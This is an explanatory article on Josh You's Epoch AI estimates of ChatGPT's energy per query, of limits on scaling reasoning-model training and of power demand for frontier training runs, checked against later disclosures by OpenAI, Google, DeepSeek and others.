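# Josh You's Epoch AI estimates of AI energy use and compute growth, and how they held up

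## Who is Josh You, and what do these estimates measure?

Josh You is a researcher at Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that collects data on the development of artificial intelligence. Most of his work is about how much computing AI companies use and how much electricity it takes. Companies publish little about either, so he estimates both from outside the companies. In 2025 he published estimates of how much energy ChatGPT uses to answer a question, how much further companies could scale up the training of "reasoning" models, and how much electric power future training runs will need. By December 2026 companies and researchers had released enough information to check much of this work.

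Josh You earned a degree in computer science and mathematics at Carleton College and worked as a software engineer and content writer before joining Epoch AI, according to his staff page, *Josh You*.

### The three works

Epoch AI published *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* on 7 February 2025. Josh You wrote it, with what he called substantial help from Alex Erben and Ege Erdil on the research and calculations, and uses "we" for their collective judgment. They estimated that a typical query uses about 0.3 watt-hours, a tenth of the figure widely cited at the time.

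In *How far can reasoning models scale*, published by Epoch AI in May 2025, You suggested that the very fast growth of reasoning training might slow within a year or so. He wrote it alone but relied on Erdil's earlier estimate of the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

Both articles appeared in Gradient Updates, a newsletter for commentary by named authors that does not necessarily represent Epoch AI's view, so they are best credited to Josh You and his helpers rather than to the institute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) includes both in a list ranked by page views.

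*Scaling Intelligence*, published in August 2025 by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), is a more formal document. EPRI, a nonprofit research organisation for the energy sector, contracted Epoch AI to prepare it. Josh You and his colleague David Owen were the principal investigators. They forecast that the largest training runs would each draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

In 2026 You's focus shifted towards chips and the money spent on them. With Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman he compiled the data behind Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and with Somala he launched a companion dataset on which companies own the chips. You and Owen (2024) had already tried to count each company's chips in *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips*. In November 2026 You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put Anthropic's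 spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for a single quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Tokens, FLOP and watts

A language model processes and generates text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word answer is roughly 400 tokens. The model is a very large collection of learned numbers called parameters. Many recent models use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, for any given token. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, has 671 billion parameters and activates 37 billion for each token.

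Researchers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. They write large totals in shorthand, so 1e26 means 1 followed by 26 zeros. Producing one token takes about two FLOP per active parameter. A hypothetical model with 10 billion active parameters would therefore use about 20 billion FLOP per token, and about 8 trillion, or 8e12, for a 400-token answer.

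Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter for each token of training text, because the computer has to adjust the model as well as run it. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Josh You used this rule to show that training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 65 trillion tokens would take less than 1e26 FLOP. Six times 100 billion times 65 trillion is 3.9e25, and reaching 1e26 would take well over 100 trillion tokens.

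In pre-training, a model learns to predict a huge body of text, most of it written by people. Later, in reasoning training, it attempts difficult problems and is rewarded through reinforcement learning for solving them. The two stages can use very different amounts of compute. Pre-training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3e24 FLOP, and Erdil estimated that the reasoning training that turned it into DeepSeek-R1 took about 6e23, a fifth as much.

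"Training compute" means the FLOP used in both stages of a model's final training run. It excludes experiments and failed runs, which is a large omission, since Epoch AI concluded from media reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. The "compute frontier" is the training compute of the largest runs at a given date. In early 2025 it was roughly 4e26 FLOP, EPRI's figure for Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. GPT-4 used about a twentieth of that two years earlier.

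Nvidia's H100, the chip used in most of these calculations, has a theoretical maximum speed of about 1e15 FLOP per second, but no chip reaches its maximum in practice. Utilisation is the share of that maximum a chip achieves. It is typically 30 to 40% in large training runs, and You roughly assumes 10% for inference. At 10%, the invented model's answer uses 0.08 seconds of an H100's time.

A watt measures how fast a machine uses energy, and a watt-hour is the energy it uses by drawing one watt for an hour. Suppose the chip, together with its share of the server and the cooling, draws 1,000 watts. In 0.08 seconds it uses 80 watt-seconds, which is about 0.022 watt-hours because an hour has 3,600 seconds.

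The ChatGPT article is about energy in this sense, while the EPRI report is about peak power, the most that a data centre can draw at one moment. A utility planning a substation needs to know the peak power because it determines the size of the grid connection. A training run at 100 megawatts for 100 days uses as much energy as one at 50 megawatts for 200 days (240,000 megawatt-hours), but it needs twice the grid connection.

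An energy estimate also depends on which equipment it counts. An H100 chip has a power rating of 700 watts. The xAI data centre in Memphis that trained Grok 3 had a peak capacity of around 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1,500 watts each, including servers, networking and cooling. Counting only the chips would miss more than half of that.

### Why outsiders have to estimate

The companies know most of these numbers but seldom release them. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, produced annually by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers out of 100 on what they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training compute was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. Google, OpenAI and xAI are among six developers that score zero for basic information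 about their models, including model size, according to the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies are no more open about energy. Stanford (2025) listed ten, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, that disclosed none of the key environmental information the index covers.

AI companies usually withhold model size and training compute for competitive reasons, since rivals could learn a good deal from them about how a company works. In the energy article, Josh You acknowledged that trade secrets might make disclosure difficult, but thought that public confusion, including exaggerated ideas of how much energy a query uses, didn't help AI developers either.

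The information that does come out tends to be partial. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and that outsiders generally guess too high. He acknowledged that publishing this put the company at a competitive disadvantage, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Still, the figure is only an upper limit for "most" of the models and doesn't give the training compute of any one of them.

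OpenAI is the only leading developer to have directly disclosed its total computing capacity over time in units of power: about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Josh You converted those figures into chips, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, at 1.0 million to 2.5 million, because he had to guess how Google divides its chips between the lab and everything else. Both ranges cover research, training and inference together, so neither gives the size of any one training run.

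### Multiplying a chain of assumptions

Josh You generally estimates an unknown quantity by breaking it into parts that are easier to look up or bound, putting a number on each, and multiplying them. The accuracy of the result depends on those numbers, and it is easy to misjudge how their errors combine.

An outsider would have to guess at least three things about the invented model. Guesses of 10 billion active parameters, 400 tokens per answer and 10% utilisation, together with the assumed chip, give 0.022 watt-hours per answer. If the true values are 20 billion parameters, 800 tokens and 5% utilisation, each guess is off by a factor of two, which is not bad for this kind of work, but the true figure is about 0.18 watt-hours, eight times the estimate. If the model instead has 20 billion parameters but its answers average 200 tokens, and the utilisation guess is right, the two errors cancel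 and the estimate is correct by luck.

Usually the errors partly cancel. If the three errors are independent and each is typically a factor of two in either direction, the product is typically off by a factor of 2 to the power √3, or about 3.3. (On a logarithmic scale the errors add, and independent errors add as the square root of the sum of their squares.) So a long chain of assumptions is not as unreliable as it looks. But because errors can cancel, a published company total that matches the estimate is good evidence for the total and much weaker evidence for the individual assumptions.

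In the energy article, Josh You tried to pick the higher-energy value at every step. Errors in the same direction do not cancel out, so his estimate should be higher than the true value. Epoch AI noted that other assumptions could lower the estimate to around 0.1 watt-hours or raise it to between 1 and 4 watt-hours.

The EPRI report applies the same method to growth rates:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

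In EPRI's worked example, training compute grows fourfold a year, training runs get 26% longer and hardware gets 40% more efficient. Dividing 4 by 1.26 and then by 1.4 gives a 2.27-fold annual increase in power demand. The 40% figure comes from nine widely used AI chips. A broader set of about 47 chips gave 26%, which raises the annual increase to 2.52-fold. Compounded over five years, the first rate gives about a 60-fold increase and the second about a 100-fold increase.

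You and Owen dealt with this by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each of the three growth rates from its plausible range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of results becomes the forecast range. The weak point is that the simulation treats the three rates as independent. The length of a run is part of its training compute, so a company that stops lengthening its runs may end up with less compute, whereas the formula implies that it would build a bigger cluster. The report raises this objection itself and offers a plain extrapolation of past power growth as a more conservative alternative to the main forecast.

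### What would show each claim right or wrong

The ChatGPT figure estimates how much energy a query used at the time, in February 2025. The ideal test would use electricity meters and server logs from the data centres that ran ChatGPT to divide the energy used by the number of queries answered. It would cover ordinary text questions to the same model and include the energy used by servers and cooling. Company figures rarely fit that description exactly. A later model that used ten times as much energy would matter to anyone worried about AI's energy use, but it would not make the 2025 estimate wrong.

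The claim about reasoning models is a conditional projection. Josh You argued that if compute for reasoning training kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach the compute frontier "perhaps within a year", and after that could grow only as fast as the frontier itself, about fourfold a year. Testing the projection requires first checking whether that condition held. If companies slowed down sooner, for example because they ran short of suitable training problems, the projection would be untested, not refuted. You also made a softer claim, that progress in the models' abilities "may" slow as well. Compute data can't settle this because, as he acknowledged, better algorithms or training data might keep progress fast. The headline of TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025) left out the condition and changed "may" to "will".

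The EPRI numbers are a forecast for 2030, and the direct test will be the power draw of that year's largest training run. Until then, one can compare the forecast growth rate, and the report's interim figure of 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028, with what companies build. That comparison will always lag by some months because developers don't usually announce when a training run starts. The forecast range covers the 10th to the 90th percentile of the simulation, so even a perfect model would miss it one time in five. The question in the summary of the report, Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, is how high demand could go "if trends continue", and the forecast does not model in detail whether anyone can supply that much electricity. But the same summary concludes that the largest runs "will likely" draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, so if grid connections hold them to 2 gigawatts in 2030, the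 forecast will still have been too high.

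## How much energy does a ChatGPT query use, and was 0.3 watt-hours right?

Before 2025 the usual answer was about 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, estimated for the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI needed 28,936 of Nvidia's A100 chips to run ChatGPT, assuming 13 million people a day got 15 responses each. Alex de Vries (2023), in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*, used that chip count to put ChatGPT's electricity use at 564 megawatt-hours a day, which is 2.9 watt-hours for each of the 195 million responses.

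Patel and Ahmad wanted to know what ChatGPT cost to run, and they asked readers to challenge their assumptions. They assumed a model with 175 billion parameters, all active, and a "sequence length of 4k", which Josh You read as 4,000 tokens of input. They also assumed an average response of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, which is far longer than most chatbot responses.

Better chips explain surprisingly little of the drop from 3 watt-hours to 0.3. Josh You cut the answer from 2,000 tokens to 500, a factor of 4, and the active parameters from 175 billion to 100 billion, a factor of 1.75. Together those make a factor of 7. The newer H100 chip, along with different assumptions about power and idle time, supplies the remaining 1.4. With 500-token answers, de Vries would have got roughly 0.7 watt-hours for the ChatGPT of early 2023, so the old figure was probably too high from the start.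 (Patel and Ahmad did think their total fitted public remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so it had some outside support.)

### Josh You's calculation

In his Epoch AI article, Josh You took GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main general-purpose model, as the reference case:

- 500 tokens × 2 FLOP × 100 billion active parameters = 1e14 FLOP
- 1e14 FLOP ÷ 9.89e14 FLOP per second = about 0.1 seconds on an H100 at full speed
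- 0.1 seconds ÷ 10% utilisation = about 1 second
- 1 second × 1,500 watts × 70% = 1,050 watt-seconds (joules), or 0.29 watt-hours

OpenAI has never disclosed the size of GPT-4o. Epoch AI had earlier estimated it at 200 billion total parameters, give or take a factor of two. Josh You took the top of that range, 400 billion, and assumed that a quarter of the parameters are active. In known models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the active share ranges from more than a quarter, in Mistral's Mixtral models, to about a twentieth, in DeepSeek-V3. He assumed a 500-token answer, although answers in a large dataset of chatbot conversations averaged fewer than 270 tokens.

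The power figures have better support. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, and the data centre adds another 10 to 20%. The 70% figure comes from Microsoft researchers, who found that chips running language models typically draw 60 to 80% of their rated power.

Utilisation is harder to estimate. A chip generating an answer spends much of its time waiting for memory, because it has to read the model's parameters again for each new token. Operators share each read among many users by answering them in a batch. Even so, Epoch AI's later *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models this stage as limited by memory speed at every batch size.

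Josh You inferred his 10% utilisation figure from prices. Any company can host Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B, so competition presumably keeps the price close to cost. Generating a million tokens takes about 8e17 FLOP, and an H100 using 8-bit arithmetic could do 7.2e18 FLOP in an hour at full speed. Renting an H100 cost about $2 an hour, so a million tokens should have cost about 22 cents. Providers charged $3.50 on average. He concluded that they needed roughly ten times as many chips as they would at full utilisation.

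Taken literally, those prices imply about 6%, and the true figure is higher if the prices include any profit. The price calculation uses the H100's 8-bit speed, while the energy calculation uses its 16-bit speed, which is half as fast. This difference nearly cancels the rounding from 6% to 10%. At $2 an hour, $3.50 buys 1.75 hours of H100 time, which works out to 1.3e14 FLOP per second, close to the 1e14 that the energy estimate assumes. So 10% is a fair reading of the evidence, at least for Llama. OpenAI's servers may differ, and Josh You's full range of 0.1 to 4 watt-hours is wide enough to include the figure he was criticising.

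These estimates are for a short typed question. If the user uploads a document, the model has to process it first, using a mechanism called attention that relates the tokens to one another. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input length. Josh You and his helpers estimated about 2.5 watt-hours for an input of 10,000 tokens, similar to a long magazine article, and about 40 watt-hours for 100,000 tokens, or roughly 200 pages. Ten times the input takes sixteen times the energy, rather than a hundred, because the rest of the processing grows only in proportion to length. The model stores the results, so it doesn't have to process the document again for a follow-up question.

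I would be wrong to lean on the 40 watt-hours, as Josh You himself more or less warned.

Google was already accepting inputs of one to two million tokens. Processing them would take a huge amount of compute if compute grew with the square of input length, so Google had almost certainly found a more efficient method. Outsiders didn't know whether OpenAI had done the same.

### What OpenAI and Google disclosed

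Four months after the article, Altman wrote on his blog that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours" (quoted in Willison, 2025). That is very close to 0.3, but Altman gave no method. As BGR's *How Much Energy Does Each ChatGPT Prompt Really Use?* points out, he didn't say whether the average covered one model or several. He also didn't say whether OpenAI had measured it. OpenAI's help page *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025) dismisses the 3 watt-hour claims as often based on speculation and outdated assumptions.

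Google published a measurement of the energy used by its Gemini apps in August 2025. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the energy used by the machines that serve the apps and divided it by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours. The AI chips used 0.14 of that, the ordinary processors and memory beside them 0.06, idle machines held in reserve 0.02, and cooling and other overhead 0.02. The measurement excluded training, data storage, outside networks and the user's own device.

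Many benchmarks count only the chips, and run them under near-ideal conditions. When Elsworth and colleagues imitated this by counting only the chips in their most efficient data centres, the result fell from 0.24 to 0.10 watt-hours. The 0.24 figure is the fairer comparison with Josh You's estimate, because his 1,500 watts per chip includes servers and cooling. The Gemini measurement shows that a few tenths of a watt-hour is normal for a large chatbot, but it can't show what ChatGPT used, because Gemini is a different product that runs largely on Google's own chips.

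Elsworth and colleagues reported that the energy used by Google's median Gemini prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, which implies about 8 watt-hours in May 2024. By that measure, even de Vries's 3 watt-hours would have been too low for Gemini nine months before Josh You's article. In 2026 Google was still citing the May 2025 analysis, with a warning that energy per prompt may change as its models and its users' behaviour change.

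Altman gave a figure for an average query, Google for a median one and Josh You for a "typical" one, and these can differ widely. Google chose the median because a few very long answers can raise an average but barely change a median. It calculates this median in an unusual way. It works out the average energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models by that average, and reports the figure for the model that serves the prompt at the halfway point. Moving most users to a smaller model could therefore make the reported number drop suddenly. Mytton also notes in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts* that Google never precisely defines a "prompt".

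Microsoft researchers Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* that ordinary queries to large models use a median of 0.31 watt-hours. They also calculated that a billion such queries would use 0.73 gigawatt-hours, an average of 0.73 watt-hours each. The average is higher partly because it includes an allowance for spare capacity and networking, and partly because long answers raise it. If Altman's 0.34 watt-hours is a true average over all of ChatGPT's traffic, the typical query probably used less, and Josh You's estimate was a little high, as he intended.

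### Does the agreement confirm the assumptions?

The Microsoft estimate is a better test of the method than Altman's number because it replaces a guess about utilisation with published measurements of how many tokens per second a fully loaded H100 server produces with various open models. Oviedo and colleagues combined these measurements with the server's power draw. Half of their simulated queries used between 0.16 and 0.60 watt-hours. The researchers all work for Microsoft, which has supplied much of OpenAI's computing, but they used public benchmarks.

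Open models also allow a direct check of Josh You's recipe, since their sizes are known. The ML.ENERGY benchmark, which measures the electricity that chips use while running such models, recorded 0.21 watt-hours per response for Llama 3.1 405B, with answers averaging 367 tokens. Scaling that up by Google's ratio of total energy to chip energy gives about 0.36 watt-hours, less than the 0.88 that Josh You's recipe gives for the same answer. But Willison reports that journalists using earlier results from the benchmark got 6,706 joules for this model, or 1.9 watt-hours, which is more than the recipe gives. They had doubled the chip energy to cover everything else.

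The recipe does much worse on DeepSeek-R1, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. ML.ENERGY measured 7.45 watt-hours per answer, with answers averaging 11,287 tokens, on chips newer and more efficient than the H100. For H100s, the recipe gives 2.5 watt-hours, while Oviedo and colleagues put the equivalent measurement at 20.9. A likely reason is that counting FLOP misses most of the energy used to read memory. Different users' tokens use different parts of the model, so with a large batch the chips read nearly all the parameters. In a long answer, they also read a growing store of earlier results. Josh You thought there was a good chance that DeepSeek's models used less energy per token than GPT-4o, but this evidence makes that doubtful.

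He assumed that GPT-4o also activates only some of its parameters, so its utilisation may have been well below 10%. His high guesses for parameter count and answer length could have offset this error. If GPT-4o had 50 billion active parameters and wrote 250-token answers, a query would use 0.07 watt-hours at 10% utilisation but 0.29 at 2.5%, which matches the published estimate. Altman's figure fits these assumptions as well as it fits the original ones. The total of 0.3 watt-hours therefore looks right to within about a factor of two for an ordinary text question in early 2025, but the parameter count, answer length and utilisation behind it remain unconfirmed.

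Epoch AI has since published a figure twice as high, but it includes a share of the energy spent on developing the model. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) puts the total for a 100-word message to a free chatbot at around 0.6 watt-hours. Ostrovsky doesn't show the calculation or separate the energy for the response from the energy for development, but says a response takes about 100 trillion operations (1e14), the same number Josh You used.

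The energy used to develop models could plausibly account for the whole increase. In his article, Josh You wrote that models like GPT-4o trained at 20 to 25 megawatts for about three months and that ChatGPT handled a billion messages a day. Spread over nine months of messages, the training run adds about 0.18 watt-hours to each one, not counting experiments or failed runs. So the 0.6 watt-hour figure isn't evidence that answering a simple question takes more energy than it did in 2025.

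### Reasoning models and coding agents

Reasoning models use more tokens because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. In February 2025 Josh You put five questions from his own chat history to several models, which he called a rough sanity check. GPT-4o averaged 540 tokens, OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o1 averaged 1,374 and 1,392, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,794. If the energy per token were the same, 2.5 times as many tokens would raise the estimate from 0.3 to about 0.75 watt-hours. But he didn't know the size of o1 or o3-mini, and thought the smaller model might use less energy overall.

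Oviedo and colleagues later estimated a much bigger increase for hard problems. Their median for queries with around 5,000 tokens of output was 3.9 watt-hours, thirteen times their figure for ordinary queries. They took that length from data on benchmark questions, which are harder than most of what people ask a chatbot, so their estimate doesn't contradict the five-question test. They calculated that total energy use would more than double if a tenth of queries were this long.

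Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours describes ChatGPT before GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after his post. *How much energy does AI really use?* (Peters, 2025) reports outside estimates for GPT-5 as high as 40 watt-hours per prompt. The 40 watt-hour estimate didn't use internal data, and BGR notes that OpenAI hasn't shared any figures for the model.

Coding agents differ even more from the query in the 2025 estimate. A user types one instruction, and the agent reads files, runs commands and edits code, calling the model again at each step with the whole conversation so far. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) analyzed logs of his own work with Anthropic's Claude Code. His median session involved 24 model calls and 592,000 tokens, and he estimated that it used 41 watt-hours. He estimated about 1,300 watt-hours for a median working day, with two or three agents running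 at once.

Couch built those figures on Josh You's 40 watt-hour estimate for long inputs, so they can't confirm it. Couch split the energy between input and output according to Anthropic's prices, and assumed that rereading stored text uses a tenth as much energy as processing it afresh. In reply, Josh You multiplied Couch's energy use per dollar by Anthropic's annual revenue of roughly $10 billion, which implies about 85 megawatts for inference. He estimated that Anthropic used more than 80. That rules out a large overestimate, but since 80 megawatts is only a lower limit, Couch's figures could still be far too low.

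Zeke Hausfather, who works at the payments company Stripe, analyzed eight weeks of his own logs in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (Skeptical Science, August 2026). His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. His best estimate is 150 watt-hours per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290, and about 600 watt-hours for the median session. About 96% of the tokens were stored text that the agent was rereading, so the estimate depends heavily on how much energy rereading uses. Anthropic publishes no figures per token or per prompt, so Hausfather tried 1%, 10% and 25% of the energy of fresh input. One of his three methods uses Couch's rates, which draw on Josh You's.

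Hausfather is a heavy user, and his sessions were far longer than Couch's. According to Ostrovsky, more than 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots. For a short question to one of those, 0.3 watt-hours is still a reasonable figure, but it is a poor guide to other uses. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that even the average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, has about 6,000 tokens of input, whereas Josh You assumed a question short enough for the input to be negligible. One of Couch's ordinary working days uses as much energy as more than 4,000 chatbot questions at 0.3 watt-hours each.

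## How far could reasoning training be scaled up, and did progress slow?

Reasoning models were less than a year old when Josh You asked how long their training could keep growing. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, the full o1 that December and its successor o3 in April 2025. In his Epoch AI article the following month, he started from three premises:

- OpenAI gave o3 ten times as much reasoning training as o1, measured in compute, and released it four months later.
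- Reasoning training still took less compute than the largest training runs, which were above 1e26 FLOP.
- Those largest runs were growing about fourfold a year.

On these premises, reasoning training could grow tenfold every few months only until it caught up, "perhaps within a year", and the models might improve more slowly after that.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, illustrates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* why the early growth was so easy. Suppose reasoning training costs 1% as much as pre-training. A tenfold increase then raises the total bill from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training, which a company would barely notice. A second tenfold increase raises the total to 2 times the cost of pre-training, and a third raises it to 11 times. From there, every tenfold increase in reasoning training raises the whole bill almost tenfold.

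### The evidence in May 2025

The tenfold jump from o1 to o3 comes from a chart that OpenAI showed when it launched o3. The chart plots scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against training compute, but OpenAI left off the amounts and the presenters didn't say what kind of compute they meant. Josh You inferred that it was reasoning compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart had about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still scored around 25%, and a model with that little training in total would probably have done very badly on AIME.

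The four-month gap is less reliable. It runs from the full release of o1 to the release of o3, but o3 came out seven months after the o1 preview, and OpenAI had announced o3 well before releasing it. Release dates are only a rough guide to when a company trained a model.

OpenAI has not said how much compute either model used, so Josh You looked for proxies. One was DeepSeek-R1, which had benchmark scores very similar to o1's. Ege Erdil had estimated that R1's reasoning training generated about 2 trillion tokens and used 6e23 FLOP, which cost about $1 million. But o1 costs much more to run than R1, so it is probably a bigger model whose training took more compute per token.

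Nvidia disclosed that the reinforcement learning for its Llama-Nemotron Ultra model took 140,000 H100-hours. At 30% utilisation, that is about 1.5e23 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute Meta used to pre-train the model that Nvidia started from. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used far less. It trained for 90 rounds, with 64 problems per round and eight attempts at each problem. If an attempt averaged 10,000 tokens, which Josh You read off a graph, the model generated 460 million tokens. At six FLOP per token for each of its 14 billion parameters, that is about 4e19 FLOP.

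But before the reinforcement learning, Nvidia and Microsoft took a shortcut by training their models on worked solutions, many of them written by other companies' reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 for Nvidia, o3-mini for Microsoft). A company at the frontier has no better model to copy from. Josh You concluded that these two cases provided little evidence about o3, though they did show that a good benchmark score doesn't reveal how much reasoning training a model had.

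Josh You's last clue was a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei wrote that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning, that going from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for "huge gains", and that companies were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions. DeepSeek-V3 cost about $6 million for 3e24 FLOP, and at that price hundreds of millions of dollars would buy roughly 1e26 FLOP. Josh You wasn't sure whether Amodei had particular models in mind, and Amodei could only have been guessing about other companies.

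### When would reasoning training catch up?

Take Erdil's 6e23 FLOP as the starting point, growing tenfold every four months, and 1e26 for the largest runs, growing fourfold a year. After *t* months the two are equal when

6e23 × 10^(t/4) = 1e26 × 4^(t/12)

Taking logarithms gives 23.78 + 0.25t = 26 + 0.05t, so t is about 11 months, when both would be at about 3.6e26 FLOP.

The estimated date depends more on the growth rate than on the starting point. If the estimate for R1 is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by only five months. Using Grok 3's figure of 4e26 as the starting point for the largest runs gives 14 months. Tenfold growth every three months gives 8 months and every five months gives 15, which is about the range that Josh You considered. Tenfold growth every seven months, the gap between the o1 preview and o3, gives two years. "Perhaps within a year" was a fair summary,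 but it depended heavily on a growth rate taken from a single pair of models.

### What DeepSeek and xAI disclosed

DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed paper on R1 in *Nature* in September 2025. In its supplement, DeepSeek reported that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the underlying model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Erdil's estimate of $1 million was more than three times the reported cost of training R1.

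The details allow a check in FLOP as well. DeepSeek trained R1 for 80 hours on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for export to China, as CTV News reported. That would have cost only about $80,000 at $2 per chip-hour. BestHub's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train, Hits Nature Cover* accounts for the rest: 198 hours for R1-Zero, an earlier version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and 5,000 chip-hours spent preparing training examples. With 512 chips throughout, the total is about 147,000 chip-hours, which at $2 each comes to $294,000. (BestHub gives the number of chips as 648, but then the sum doesn't work.)

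The two reinforcement learning runs took a total of about 142,000 chip-hours, almost the same as Nvidia's 140,000. The same conversion gives 1.5e23 FLOP, a quarter of Erdil's estimate. With this lower number, the calculation above puts the meeting point at 14 months instead of 11.

At xAI it came much sooner. In July 2025, two months after Josh You's article, the company launched Grok 4 with a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord reproduces the chart and treats it as the point at which scaling up no longer takes little extra compute. The chart is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's paper because it comes from a launch video. It might also count chip time rather than FLOP. Reinforcement learning generates a great many answers, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, so equal chip time could mean less computing work.

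In November 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached the same point but were "probably not far off". He also suggested that GPT-5, released less than four months after o3, had another ten times as much reinforcement learning. He inferred this from GPT-5's performance, using a rule he had derived from o1 and o3, so although it would fit the projected pace, it isn't independent evidence of it.

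AI companies are reluctant to reveal how much they spend on reinforcement learning, which makes its growth in 2026 hard to follow, but growth of tenfold every four months must have ended. If reasoning training had grown at that rate from R1's 1.5e23 FLOP in January 2025, it would have passed 5e28 FLOP by December 2026. At the price DeepSeek paid for computing, one such run would cost about $100 billion, ten times what Anthropic spends in a quarter on all its computing and infrastructure. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP in total, including reinforcement learning. Josh You was right that the growth could not last, but it is much less clear when it slowed and whether it settled at fourfold a year.

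### Did the models' progress slow?

Slower growth in compute could have meant much slower gains in ability. OpenAI's charts show scores rising by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in reasoning training. Growing tenfold every four months gives three such increases a year, while growing fourfold a year gives only 0.6 of one. If nothing else had mattered, progress would have fallen to a fifth of its earlier speed.

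Josh You didn't predict that, since better data or algorithms might have caused most of the progress so far. He also thought it "very likely" that o3 had not reached the ceiling in either compute or ability. But he warned that companies might run out of suitable problems to train on, that skill in mathematics and coding might not carry over to vaguer tasks, and that the experiments needed to get reasoning training to work might cost far more than the final run.

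Press coverage left out much of this. TechRepublic wrote in its headline that innovations "will slow" and told readers that rapid gains were "nearing practical and economic ceilings", although it quoted Josh You's own hedged wording further down. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* was more careful, correctly applying the fourfold figure to compute and reporting his doubts about data and hidden development costs.

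The best available test of whether progress slowed is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, with GPT-5 fixed at 150 and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. In an analysis covering models up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by about 15 points a year over the latest two years, up from about 8 over the two before, with the change in April 2024. The earlier rate relies partly on scores from before 2023, which are very uncertain.

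In an update covering 2023 to September 2026, Epoch AI analyzed reasoning models separately. It found that the best ones had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the models before them. A straight line fits the reasoning models' scores well, with no sign of a slowdown.

Individual records are noisier. The best score rose 10 points in the seven months before o3, then 15 points in the year after it, to 162 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. That is a slightly slower monthly rate, but each score is uncertain by a few points. The rate then picked up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The earlier trend pointed to about 168 for that month, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, so the new record was at the top of that range. Bogaart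 and colleagues caution that it is only one data point. Epoch AI had also just changed how it calculates the index, though this moved scores by only about a point on average.

The speed-up may not extend to everything that people want from AI. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures showed one, and all three lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer automatically. That also makes them easy subjects for reinforcement learning. The fourth, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine learning task, without outside tools, and progress on it stayed on its old line. (It has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.)

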